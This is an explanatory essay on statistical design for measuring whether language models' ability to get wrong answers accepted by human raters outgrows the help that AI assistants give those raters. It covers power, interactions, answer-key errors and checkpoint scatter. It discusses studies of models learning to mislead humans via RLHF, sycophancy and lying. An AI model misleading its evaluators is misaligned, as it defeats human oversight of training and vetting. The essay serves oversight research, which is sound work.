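# How many human judgments and model checkpoints it takes to show that AI deception of evaluators is outgrowing AI assistance

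## What are the two trends, and when do they diverge?

Companies that build language models depend on people to check what those models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. When a rater misses a mistake, this training rewards the model for making it. Before a model is released, people also read its answers, programs or plans and decide whether they are correct or safe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) trace all of this oversight back to human judgment, and argue that the judging gets harder because each new generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs.

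More raters do not always help. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point to research tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment errs systematically. Most people make these errors in the same direction, so averaging over more raters does not remove them.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to reward the right behavior when people cannot efficiently judge it. One remedy that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists is to give the human judge an AI assistant, which has worked in some early experiments. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than either the assistant alone or people without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), model-written critiques caught many more deliberately inserted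 programming errors than human reviewers did. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in AI-written sentences. On 280 hard cases, search results and quoted evidence from an AI assistant raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

As models get stronger, people may accept more of their wrong answers, and AI help may catch more of the wrong answers that people would otherwise have accepted. Oversight depends on which of the two grows faster.

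### One wrong sentence, judged with and without help

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and a model replies that it opened in 1859. The canal opened in 1869, but digging began in 1859, so a quick search turns up the wrong date and makes it look plausible. One person checks the answer alone, and another checks it with an assistant that has already gathered search results and quotations, as in the task of Jain and colleagues. Either person may accept or reject the answer.

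The model that wrote the sentence is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the system under study. A *policy checkpoint* is a version of the policy at one level of strength, either a saved stage of a training run or a separate model. The *capability scale* x measures that strength from 0 for the weakest policy in the experiment to 1 for the strongest. An *item* is a question together with the policy's output, and the experimenter knows whether the output is correct. A *rater* is a person who judges the output. The experiment's two *arms* are judging with assistance and judging without it.

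The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. Write F0(x) for this rate without assistance, at capability x, and F1(x) for the rate with assistance. The *assistance benefit* is the difference between them on the same outputs:

A(x) = F0(x) − F1(x)

The rest of this section uses invented numbers. Raters accept 20% of the wrong sentences from the weakest policy (x = 0) unaided and 10% with help. For the strongest policy (x = 1), they accept 50% unaided and 35% with help. The benefit of help is therefore 10 percentage points at x = 0 and 15 points at x = 1.

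"Deception" here means only that people accept wrong outputs, whether or not the policy intends to mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured it the same way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training setup in that study cut off much of the text the models needed. They re-ran one setting with repairs and could not reproduce the training result, but they did not repeat the human study. The experimenter has to decide in advance which assistant to pair with each policy, because F1(x) means something different if the assistant stays the same throughout than if it grows stronger along with the policy.

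### Divergence is a rise in assisted false acceptance

The two trends *diverge* when false acceptance without assistance rises faster with capability than the assistance benefit does. In symbols, slope(F0) is greater than slope(A). Since A is F0 minus F1, its slope is slope(F0) minus slope(F1), and so

slope(F0) − slope(A) = slope(F0) − [slope(F0) − slope(F1)] = slope(F1)

In the example, F0 rises by 30 points and the benefit by 5. The 25-point difference equals the rise in F1, from 10% to 35%. Testing for divergence therefore means testing whether people *with* help accept more wrong outputs as the policy gets stronger.

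The unassisted arm has dropped out, and strictly, a test for divergence does not need it. But F1 can rise for two reasons. Either unaided raters get worse and the help does not make up for it, or unaided raters hold steady and the help itself gets worse. Only the first is a case of deception outgrowing assistance, and we need the unassisted arm to tell which one happened.

With the unassisted arm, a study can also test whether assistance helps at all (A(x) > 0) and whether that benefit grows (slope(A) > 0). Readers easily confuse these questions with whether the trends diverge. In the example, assistance helps and its benefit grows, but the trends still diverge. A study could truthfully report that assistance helps, and helps most with the strongest models, while assisted raters accept more than three times as many wrong outputs as before.

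One should expect this combination by default. If an assistant always catches half of the errors that people would otherwise miss, the benefit and F1 are each half of F0, so both grow equally fast as F0 grows. To hold F1 at 10% while F0 rises from 20% to 50%, the assistant would have to go from catching half of those errors to catching four fifths.

The benefit of AI assistance may also be negative. Shi and colleagues found that groups of three raters correctly judged 89.7% of descriptions of unsafe plans for AI agents when they had no help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI assistance. The benefit was therefore about −9 and −5 points, although the comparison is observational and may partly reflect other differences between the conditions. When Jain and colleagues' assistant displayed its reasoning and a wrong verdict, raters did significantly worse than with no help.

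### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether the benefit grows can depend on the unit. Analysts of yes-or-no data often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A false acceptance rate of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. The benefit in log-odds is the log-odds of F0 minus the log-odds of F1.

| | Weakest policy (x = 0) | Strongest policy (x = 1) | Change |
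|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance without assistance, F0 | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| False acceptance with assistance, F1 | 10% | 35% | +25 points |
| Benefit in percentage points | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Benefit in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |

The same four rates give a growing benefit in one unit and a shrinking benefit in the other. This also happens in real data. In the lung cancer data in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), smoking adds 0.84 percentage points of risk for people without asbestos exposure and 3.83 for people with it, but it multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.7 in the first group and by only about 7 in the second. VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at differences whenever the number of people affected matters. For example, someone with 100 doses of a drug to hand out wants to know how many extra patients would benefit if the doses went to each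 group.

The same reasoning favors percentage points here. Out of 100 wrong outputs, assistance stops 10 from the weakest policy and 15 from the strongest, and the harm in training comes from the number of errors that get through. The argument for log-odds is that a benefit in percentage points cannot exceed F0, so it can't be large at low capability, and some of its later growth is only due to F0 rising.

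Divergence mostly avoids this problem. Log-odds always rise when a rate rises, so if F1 goes from 10% to 35% between two checkpoints, the trend is upward in either unit. The same holds for a steady rise over many checkpoints. If the curve is bumpy, though, straight lines fitted in the two units could slope in opposite directions.

### Significance, power and the smallest detectable slope

The rates above are true rates, but an experiment can only estimate them from a sample of judgments. The estimated slope for F1 will differ from the true slope, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. A result is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true slope is zero.

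*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which 65% of all people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 people would find one only about 30% of the time. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design can detect with that power. When the effect is a trend across the capability scale, we can call it the *minimum detectable slope*.

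The formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 standard errors at 5% significance and 80% power. A study therefore needs a standard error of no more than 8.9 points on the slope of F1 to detect the 25-point rise in the example.

A study with low statistical power usually misses the trend, and researchers may then conclude that assistance keeps pace with deception. That conclusion is justified only if the range of slopes compatible with the data excludes every rise large enough to matter. Even when a low-powered study finds a significant result, Card and colleagues warn that the estimate tends to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes has the wrong sign.

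Error comes from differences between raters and between checkpoints, as well as from chance in single judgments. *Rater variance* is how much raters differ in how often they accept wrong outputs, and in how that rate changes with capability or assistance. *Checkpoint scatter* is how far individual policies fall from the trend line for reasons other than sampling error. Analysts handle these together with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates average trends along with the variation between raters, items and checkpoints. Its *random slopes* let a trend differ from one rater or item to another.

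### The cost of counting F0 twice

The difference between the trends in F0 and A is the trend in F1, so the variance that matters is that of the F1 slope. Suppose the arms are equal in size and independent, so that the estimated slopes of F0 and F1 each have variance v (the square of the standard error). The slope of A is the difference between these two slopes, so its variance is 2v. An analyst who treated the estimates for F0 and A as if they came from separate experiments would add their variances and get 3v, three times the correct value.

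The extra 2v appears because F0 enters both estimates. If chance pushes the estimate of F0's slope up, it pushes the estimate of A's slope up by the same amount, and the error cancels in the subtraction. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two correlated estimates as the square root of

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation

Here the squared errors are v and 2v and the correlation is 0.71, so the last term is 2v and the total is v. Medical statisticians know this correlation well. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* discusses how X correlates with Y − X at roughly −0.71 even when X and Y are unrelated, because X is part of both quantities. The arithmetic is the same for F0 and F0 − F1, except that the correlation is positive.

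Tripling the variance makes the standard error 1.73 times too large. A study with 80% power under the correct calculation would then find a significant divergence only about 28% of the time from the same data. Using the same items in both arms reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. If the two slopes correlate at 0.5, the variance of A's slope falls to v and the incorrect sum falls to 2v, which is still twice the correct variance.

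Growth in the benefit is harder to detect than divergence. In the running example, the benefit grows by 5 points while F1 rises by 25, and the benefit's slope has twice the variance. If random variation in individual judgments were the only source of error, detecting the benefit's growth would take 50 times as many judgments as detecting divergence.

### When the identity fails

The identity holds only if F0 means the same thing in both places. It fails if F0 and the benefit are measured on different sets of wrong outputs, or if one trend is in percentage points and the other in log-odds. Most often, it fails because researchers report the benefit as a gain in accuracy over all items, including those with correct outputs.

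Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, and let R0 and R1 be the *false rejection rates* without and with assistance, the shares of correct outputs that raters judge wrong. The gain in overall accuracy is then

w × (F0 − F1) + (1 − w) × (R0 − R1)

Stronger policies are usually wrong less often, so w shrinks. Suppose it falls from 50% to 20% in the example, while false rejection stays the same in both arms. The gain in overall accuracy falls from 5 points to 3, even though the benefit on wrong outputs has grown from 10 to 15. Subtracting the trend in overall accuracy from F0's trend would give a divergence of 32 points, when the true divergence is 25.

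Assistance can raise raters' overall accuracy while helping them less, or even hurting them, on questions the model gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), raters saw a model's two leading candidate answers for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues report that one form of assistance raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% but lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that the comparison model got wrong. Treating the 2-point overall gain as the benefit of assistance would therefore mistake a loss for a gain on the questions where oversight needs help.

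### Why correct outputs count too

The false acceptance rate is also not enough on its own, because a rater who rejects everything has a rate of zero, and an assistant that flags every sentence would push raters toward rejecting more. Suppose that, for the strongest policy, help cuts false acceptance from 50% to 35% but raises false rejection from 10% to 25%. Out of 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, raters with help accept 3 fewer wrong outputs and reject 12 more correct ones. F1 alone can't show whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how harmful a missed error is.

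False rejection also helps explain a rise in F1. If assisted raters accept more wrong outputs *and* more correct ones as policies improve, they may have become more trusting, perhaps with good reason, since more of what they read is right. If they accept more wrong outputs but reject as many correct ones as before, they have become worse at telling the two apart. Shi and colleagues' results on unsafe plans look more like a shift toward trust, because accuracy with assistance rose on safe plans but fell on unsafe ones.

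*EduPanel* (2026) is a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos. Experts who checked the system's verdicts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one. Because people can notice an error without acting on it, an experimenter should measure acceptance by the judgment that the training or vetting process would actually use.

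## How many judgments does one model need?

A measured false acceptance rate is a proportion, so its sampling error depends on the true rate p and the number of judgments n. If the judgments are independent, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a true rate of 40% and 100 judgments, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 experiments would measure a rate between about 30% and 50%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes four times as many. Judgments by the same rater tend to resemble each other, so the sample sizes below, which assume independence, are minimums.

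### Telling 40% from 50%

Suppose raters accept 50% of a policy's wrong outputs when they work alone and 40% with help. Both measured rates contain sampling error, and the variances add. With n judgments in each arm, the variance of the difference is (0.25 + 0.24)/n, or 0.49/n. For 80% power, the true difference of 10 points must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2.8² × 0.49 / 0.10² = 384.2

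The experimenter therefore needs 385 judgments of wrong outputs per arm, or 770 in total. Detecting a 20-point difference (30% against 50%) would take 91 per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference (45% against 50%) would take 1,561. Rates close to zero vary less, so telling 5% from 10% takes 432 per arm.

Using the same wrong outputs in both arms can lower the number of outputs needed. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same items by looking only at those where their results differ. Here, one rater would judge each output unaided and another would judge it with help. If the two verdicts agree on 70% of the outputs, 228 outputs are enough instead of 385. The reduction is smaller when comparing checkpoints, because two checkpoints rarely write the same wrong answer, even to the same question.

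### Why a change in the benefit costs up to sixteen times as much

To find out whether the benefit of assistance grows, the experimenter has to measure it at two checkpoints and subtract. That takes four cells (two checkpoints, each with and without help), and the sampling error in each cell adds to the uncertainty of the result. Statisticians call this difference between differences an *interaction* and the benefit averaged over the checkpoints a *main effect*.

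The best-known statement of what interactions cost is Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Take N observations, each with standard deviation σ. A main effect compares two averages of N/2 observations, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

An interaction combines four averages of N/4 observations:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. Gelman supposes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which quadruples the required sample again, to sixteen times the original.

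With false acceptance rates near 40% and 50% in every cell, the judgments of wrong outputs come to:

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Cells | Judgments per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit of 10 points at one checkpoint | 2 | 385 | 770 |
| A change of 20 points in the benefit | 4 | 193 | about 770 |
| A change of 10 points in the benefit | 4 | 769 | about 3,100 |
| A change of 5 points in the benefit | 4 | 3,074 | about 12,300 |

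Some readers of Gelman's post objected that interactions need not be half the size of main effects. Gelman agreed that this depends on the application, but the interaction's standard error is still twice the main effect's. A second post under the same title (Gelman, 2023) gives examples. If a treatment's effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, estimating the interaction takes 16 times the sample size needed for the main effect. If the effects are 10 and 30, it takes 4 times the sample, and if they are 0 and 40, it takes the same sample. An assistant that is useless with weak policies and very useful with strong ones would therefore take far fewer judgments to recognize than one that is only somewhat more useful with strong policies.

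A study that spreads 770 judgments evenly over the four cells has 80% power to detect an average benefit of 10 points but, by Gelman's calculation, only 10% power to detect that the benefit grows by 5. In the rare cases where the estimated growth is statistically significant, it is on average about 17 points, more than three times the true growth.

According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, researchers very often mistakenly infer an interaction because one effect is significant and the other is not. For example, help might cut false acceptance by 11 points with a strong policy and by 9 points with a weak one, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first result is significant, but the 2-point difference between them is almost no evidence that the benefit grew.

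Detecting divergence takes far fewer judgments than detecting growth in the benefit, because it compares only two cells, both with help. In the running example, divergence would take about 40 judgments at each checkpoint, while the benefit's growth would take about 2,280 in each of four cells. (The ratio is a little above the earlier figure of 50 because the variances differ between cells.) Those 40 judgments can show that two policies differ, but not that capability explains the difference.

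### Strong policies supply few wrong outputs

All of these numbers count judgments of *wrong* outputs, since a correct output cannot be falsely accepted. If a policy is wrong with probability w, the experimenter needs on average 1/w questions with known answers to get one wrong output. Getting 385 wrong outputs therefore takes about 3,850 questions if the policy is right 90% of the time and about 770 if it is right half the time, even if both arms use the same outputs.

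As training makes a model more accurate, the study needs more questions to collect the same number of wrong answers. When *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* repaired the truncated inputs and switched to a newer base model, accuracy after training reached 72% on two-choice questions, compared with about 50% in the original setup. At 72% accuracy, collecting 385 wrong answers would take 1,375 questions.

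Current models are much more accurate than that on many tasks with checkable answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists correct or remove flawed questions in six benchmarks. On the 74 questions that remained in one of them, PRISM-Physics, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 94.6% of attempts. At that rate, one pass through the 74 questions yields about four wrong answers, and collecting 385 wrong answers would take about 7,100 questions of the same kind.

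The experimenter can also sample many answers to each question, but the wrong answers often repeat the same mistake. On one question about Feynman diagrams, the model found the three correct symmetry factors in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals instead of the factors. A rater who misses this error once will probably miss it again, so judging all four answers gives little more information than judging one.

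Finding wrong outputs requires labeled questions, but it doesn't have to require human judgments, because an experimenter with an answer key can discard most of the correct outputs before any rater sees them. Wen and colleagues did something similar, drawing 200 questions for each task with a balance of correct and incorrect outputs. But raters who see errors in half the outputs may become more suspicious than people who oversee a policy that is right 90% of the time. The measured false acceptance rate would then be too low, especially for the strongest policies.

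### A changing mix of errors can look like growing deception

Stronger policies also make different mistakes. Suppose raters always accept 20% of wrong outputs that are easy to spot and 60% of those that are harder to spot.

| Per 100 outputs | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, easy to spot | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs, hard to spot | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs that raters accept | 18 | 10 |
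| False acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |

The strong policy has stopped making most of the easy mistakes and is otherwise unchanged. Its errors are no more persuasive than before, and evaluators accept fewer of them in total, but the false acceptance rate rises by 20 points. If assistance halves the rate for both kinds of error, the assisted rate rises from 15% to 25%, and the experimenter finds divergence.

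The rate did rise among the errors that remain, but that does not show that the policy has become better at misleading people. Reporting the rate alone hides the fall from 18 accepted errors to 10, so the number of accepted errors per 100 outputs should be reported with it.

One way to hold the mix steady is to compare policies only on questions that all of them get wrong. Wen and colleagues computed false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the invented example, suppose the strong policy's 20 errors fall on questions that the weak policy also gets wrong in the same way. Both policies then have a rate of 50% on those questions, and the false trend disappears.

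But this method does not increase the supply of errors. The shared set cannot be larger than the strongest policy's set of errors, and it shrinks with every added policy. The result also covers only questions that the strongest policy gets wrong, which leaves out two thirds of the weak policy's mistakes. Where experts can sort errors by type, the experimenter can instead keep all the errors and weight each policy's results to the same mix of types.

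### Harder questions and planted errors

Oversampling hard questions produces more errors per question. If a policy is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions but 40% of hard ones, collecting 385 errors takes about 960 hard questions instead of 3,850 ordinary ones. However, questions that are hard for the policy are often hard for raters too, so false acceptance will tend to be higher on them. An experimenter who gives hard questions only to the strong policies therefore builds an upward trend in false acceptance into the design.

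The remedy is to draw questions by the same rule for every policy and then weight the results to match the ordinary mix of questions. Wen and colleagues added 50 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, then used weights to calculate overall approval and error rates. Weighting makes a few errors on ordinary questions stand for many, which magnifies the sampling error in those few judgments.

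Experimenters can avoid a shortage of wrong outputs by inserting mistakes into correct ones. This gives them as many wrong outputs as they need at every checkpoint, with labels that are almost certainly right. It is unclear whether people respond to planted mistakes as they do to natural ones.

The evidence on this comes mostly from automatic detectors. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It recognized flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to mislead. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, reports that many automatic measures depend on artificially introduced errors, and that moving from these to real errors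 is hard. Human raters might do better, but an experimenter would have to show this by comparing their accuracy on both kinds of error in at least one checkpoint.

Planted errors have a more basic problem for measuring a trend, which is that their difficulty depends on who plants them. If the same person inserts the same kinds of mistakes at every checkpoint, false acceptance could stay flat even while the policies' own errors become harder to find. If each policy writes its own planted errors, the rate may well rise with capability, but it would measure how well the policy misleads when asked to.

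### Wrong answer keys produce false divergence

If the answer key is wrong and the policy is right, the output enters the experiment as an error, and a rater who correctly accepts it counts as deceived. A few such cases hardly matter when true errors are common, but they can make up much of the sample if true errors are rare.

Assume that 3% of answer keys are wrong and that every correct answer to those questions therefore counts as an error. Raters truly accept 40% of wrong outputs alone and 25% with help, at every checkpoint, and they accept 90% of correct outputs in both arms. The experimenter would then measure:

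| True share of wrong outputs | "Errors" that are really correct | Measured rate without help | Measured rate with help | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 41% | 27% | 15 points |
| 10% | 21% | 51% | 39% | 12 points |
| 2% | 60% | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

Although neither the raters nor the assistant has changed, false acceptance with help appears to rise by 12 points between the first policy and the second, and the benefit of that help appears to shrink. Collecting more judgments would only make the estimate of this wrong trend more precise.

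Three percent is a modest assumption. Ansari and colleagues had experts examine all 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in their audit runs had been marked wrong. Only 12 were errors by the model. In 95 cases an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different but equivalent form, and in 143 the question or the reference answer was defective. A study that used these 250 cases as examples of wrong outputs would therefore have consisted mostly of grading errors and defective benchmark items.

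Programming tests have the same weakness. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

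Keeping only the questions that all policies get wrong makes matters worse, since a wrong key defeats every policy that knows the right answer. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 photographs that people had relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 image classifiers got "wrong", the figure was 61%. Guo links the quantities by

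θ = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of mislabeled images that survive the selection, f the share of all images that survive, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Here f was 3.8%. It follows that about a fifth of the mislabeled images survived, against fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Only 11% of the survivors were what such a selection is meant to find: correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name. The exact figures may not carry over to written answers, but the formula does.

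The practical remedy is to check the labels of the outputs that will enter the analysis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, re-examined every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two questions in a high-school exam with wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspect questions using a statistical method that infers question difficulty and test-taker ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. For a strong policy, an experimenter hardly needs to choose which errors to check, because examining all 385 supposed errors is a small job compared with collecting the 3,850 questions that produced them.

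Experts who check only the outputs marked wrong will miss cases where the answer key and the policy make the same mistake, because those outputs are marked correct. An answer plausible enough to mislead whoever wrote the key will probably mislead raters too, so missing these cases lowers the measured rate. To find them, experts also have to check a random sample of the outputs marked correct.

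## How many model strengths does a slope need?

With clean labels and enough judgments, an experimenter can measure one policy's false acceptance rate to within one or two percentage points. But another policy of the same strength, trained on different data or from a different random initialization, might mislead raters more or less often. A claim about capability therefore needs several policies, and extra judgments cannot make up for having too few policies.

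### The variance of a fitted slope

Suppose an experiment has K checkpoints, with n judgments of wrong outputs at each in the assisted arm. The measured rate at checkpoint k is

yₖ = a + b × xₖ + uₖ + eₖ

Here a is the rate at zero capability and b is the slope. The term uₖ is the distance between this policy's true rate and the trend line, and its standard deviation is the checkpoint scatter τ. The sampling error eₖ has variance σ²/n, where σ² = p × (1 − p). The usual least-squares estimate of the slope is

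Σ(xₖ − x̄) × yₖ / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average capability. This is a weighted sum of the measured rates. For five checkpoints evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the weights are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the middle checkpoint doesn't affect the slope at all. If the checkpoints are independent, the variance of the sum is the variance of a single rate, τ² + σ²/n, times the sum of the squared weights. That sum equals 1/Σ(xₖ − x̄)², so

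variance of the slope = (τ² + σ²/n) / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

If false acceptance is near 50%, σ is 50 points. With τ at 5 points and 200 judgments at each of the five checkpoints, the numerator is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 and the denominator is 0.625. The variance is 60, so the standard error of the slope is 7.7 points.

The variance from sampling error is σ² divided by the number of judgments per checkpoint, so more judgments reduce it. They don't reduce τ², the scatter among policies of the same strength, because judging one policy more precisely gives no information about how the others would have done. At 100 judgments per checkpoint, scatter and sampling error contribute equally to the variance. At 1,000, scatter makes up 91% of it, and even with unlimited judgments the standard error is still 6.3 points.

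Medical researchers run into this limit when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, calculated how many patients such a trial needs to detect an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. With 15 clinics per arm, 80% power requires 25 patients per clinic if differences between clinics make up 2% of the variance, and 98 if they make up 5%. At 10%, no number of patients is enough. In the example above, checkpoint scatter is only about 1% of the variance of a single judgment, but with five checkpoints it is already the main source of uncertainty in the slope.

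### Two checkpoints give a difference, not a trend

A line passes through any two points, so two checkpoints provide no information about scatter around it. The experimenter can only test whether these two policies differ. Suppose capability has no effect on false acceptance and τ is 5 points. The policies still differ for reasons unrelated to capability, and with 385 judgments of each, 37% of experiments would find a significant difference. With ten times as many judgments, 76% would. More judgments therefore make an experimenter who reads the difference as a trend more likely to be wrong.

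Research on lie detectors for language models shows how results from a single strong model can mislead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) noted that the limited evidence on more capable models was discouraging, but that testing one model cannot show whether its capability or some other characteristic explains the result. They then tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models.

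### What three, five or ten checkpoints can show

With three or more checkpoints, the distances of the points from the fitted line give an estimate of τ² + σ²/n. Fitting the line means estimating its height and slope, which leaves K − 2 *degrees of freedom* for estimating the spread. With few degrees of freedom, the estimate is unreliable, since three points may fall close to a line by luck. The 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes compatible with the data, must therefore extend more than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side. The multiplier comes from the t distribution, which NIST (2015), the US standards agency, tabulates.

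Suppose assisted raters accept 10%, 26% and 35% of the wrong outputs of three policies at capabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. The fitted slope is 25 points, with an estimated standard error of 4.0. The slope is more than six standard errors from zero, but with three checkpoints it would have to be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −26 to 76 points.

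The next table gives the typical half-width of the interval for evenly spaced checkpoints, with τ at 5 points and rates near 50%. The fourth column divides 1,000 judgments equally among the checkpoints. (The unassisted arm needs its own judgments on top of these.)

| Checkpoints | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Half-width with 1,000 judgments | Half-width with unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
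| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 102 points | 90 points |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 34 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 25 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.45 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.31 | 16 | 11 |
| 20 | 18 | 2.10 | 13 | 8 |

Three checkpoints are close to useless because they can detect only very large rises, and a rate cannot rise by more than 100 points. Ten checkpoints with 100 judgments each give a narrower interval than five checkpoints with unlimited judgments. If the true rise is 25 points, the ten-checkpoint study has about 88% power, while a study with five checkpoints of 200 judgments each has 59%. The earlier rule that a detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors assumes that the standard error is known precisely. With few checkpoints the multiplier is larger, about 4.3 for five and 3.2 for ten, so the minimum detectable slopes in these two studies are 33 and 22 points.

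For a fixed total of N judgments, spreading them over more checkpoints always helps, as long as new checkpoints cost nothing. With many evenly spaced checkpoints, the variance is close to

12 × (τ²/K + σ²/N)

The second term depends only on the total, and the first keeps shrinking as K grows.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, compared two conditions with 1,200 responses each, 200 from each of six models, and found a clear difference of 12.8 points. But the paper called its correlation across the six models inconclusive, at −0.16 with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and the paper recommends at least 15 to 20 for future work. Cochrane, which publishes the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, passes on a similar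 rule of thumb for fitting trends across studies, of at least ten studies for each characteristic and more if the studies are unevenly spread.

The slope of the assistance benefit follows the same formula but has its own scatter. If an unusually misleading policy raises false acceptance by the same number of points in both arms, the benefit does not change. Checkpoint scatter may then weaken the test for a growing benefit less than it weakens the test for divergence, although the benefit still includes sampling error from both arms.

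### How large is the scatter?

Everything above depends on τ:

| Checkpoint scatter τ | 5 checkpoints, 200 judgments each | 5 checkpoints, unlimited judgments | 10 checkpoints, 100 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 0 points | 11 points |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 43 | 40 | 26 |

If τ is below about 3.4 points, five checkpoints with unlimited judgments do better than ten with 100 each. Above that, they do worse.

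One way to estimate part of τ is to train the same model several times with different random *seeds*, the numbers that determine its starting parameters and often the order of its training data. The amount of variation differs widely between studies. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers finished one training run three times, using different data for the last tenth. The average score over ten tasks varied by about 0.1 points, but the score on one task varied by 1.7. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 points when researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. That suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the seed mattered more than any change to the data or the training recipe. The share of responses in which the model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged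 from 3% to 41%, while the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

None of these figures involves human raters. But a false acceptance rate measures one specific behavior, so it probably varies more like a single task than like an average over ten. A τ of 5 points is plausible on this evidence, and so is half or twice that. (Studies that judged many models give more direct estimates, which come later.)

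Changing the random seed also occasionally produces an outlier. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five small model sizes. Most runs trained similarly, but some were outliers. With five evenly spaced checkpoints, an outlier that is off by 20 points moves the slope by 16 points if it is the strongest checkpoint and does not change it if it is the middle one.

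If repeated runs with different seeds established τ accurately in advance, the experimenter would not have to estimate it from the checkpoints' distances to the line. The multiplier for five checkpoints would fall from 3.18 to 1.96, and the half-width from 25 to 15 points. However, these runs capture only the random variation in training, and policies that also differ in data or method will scatter more.

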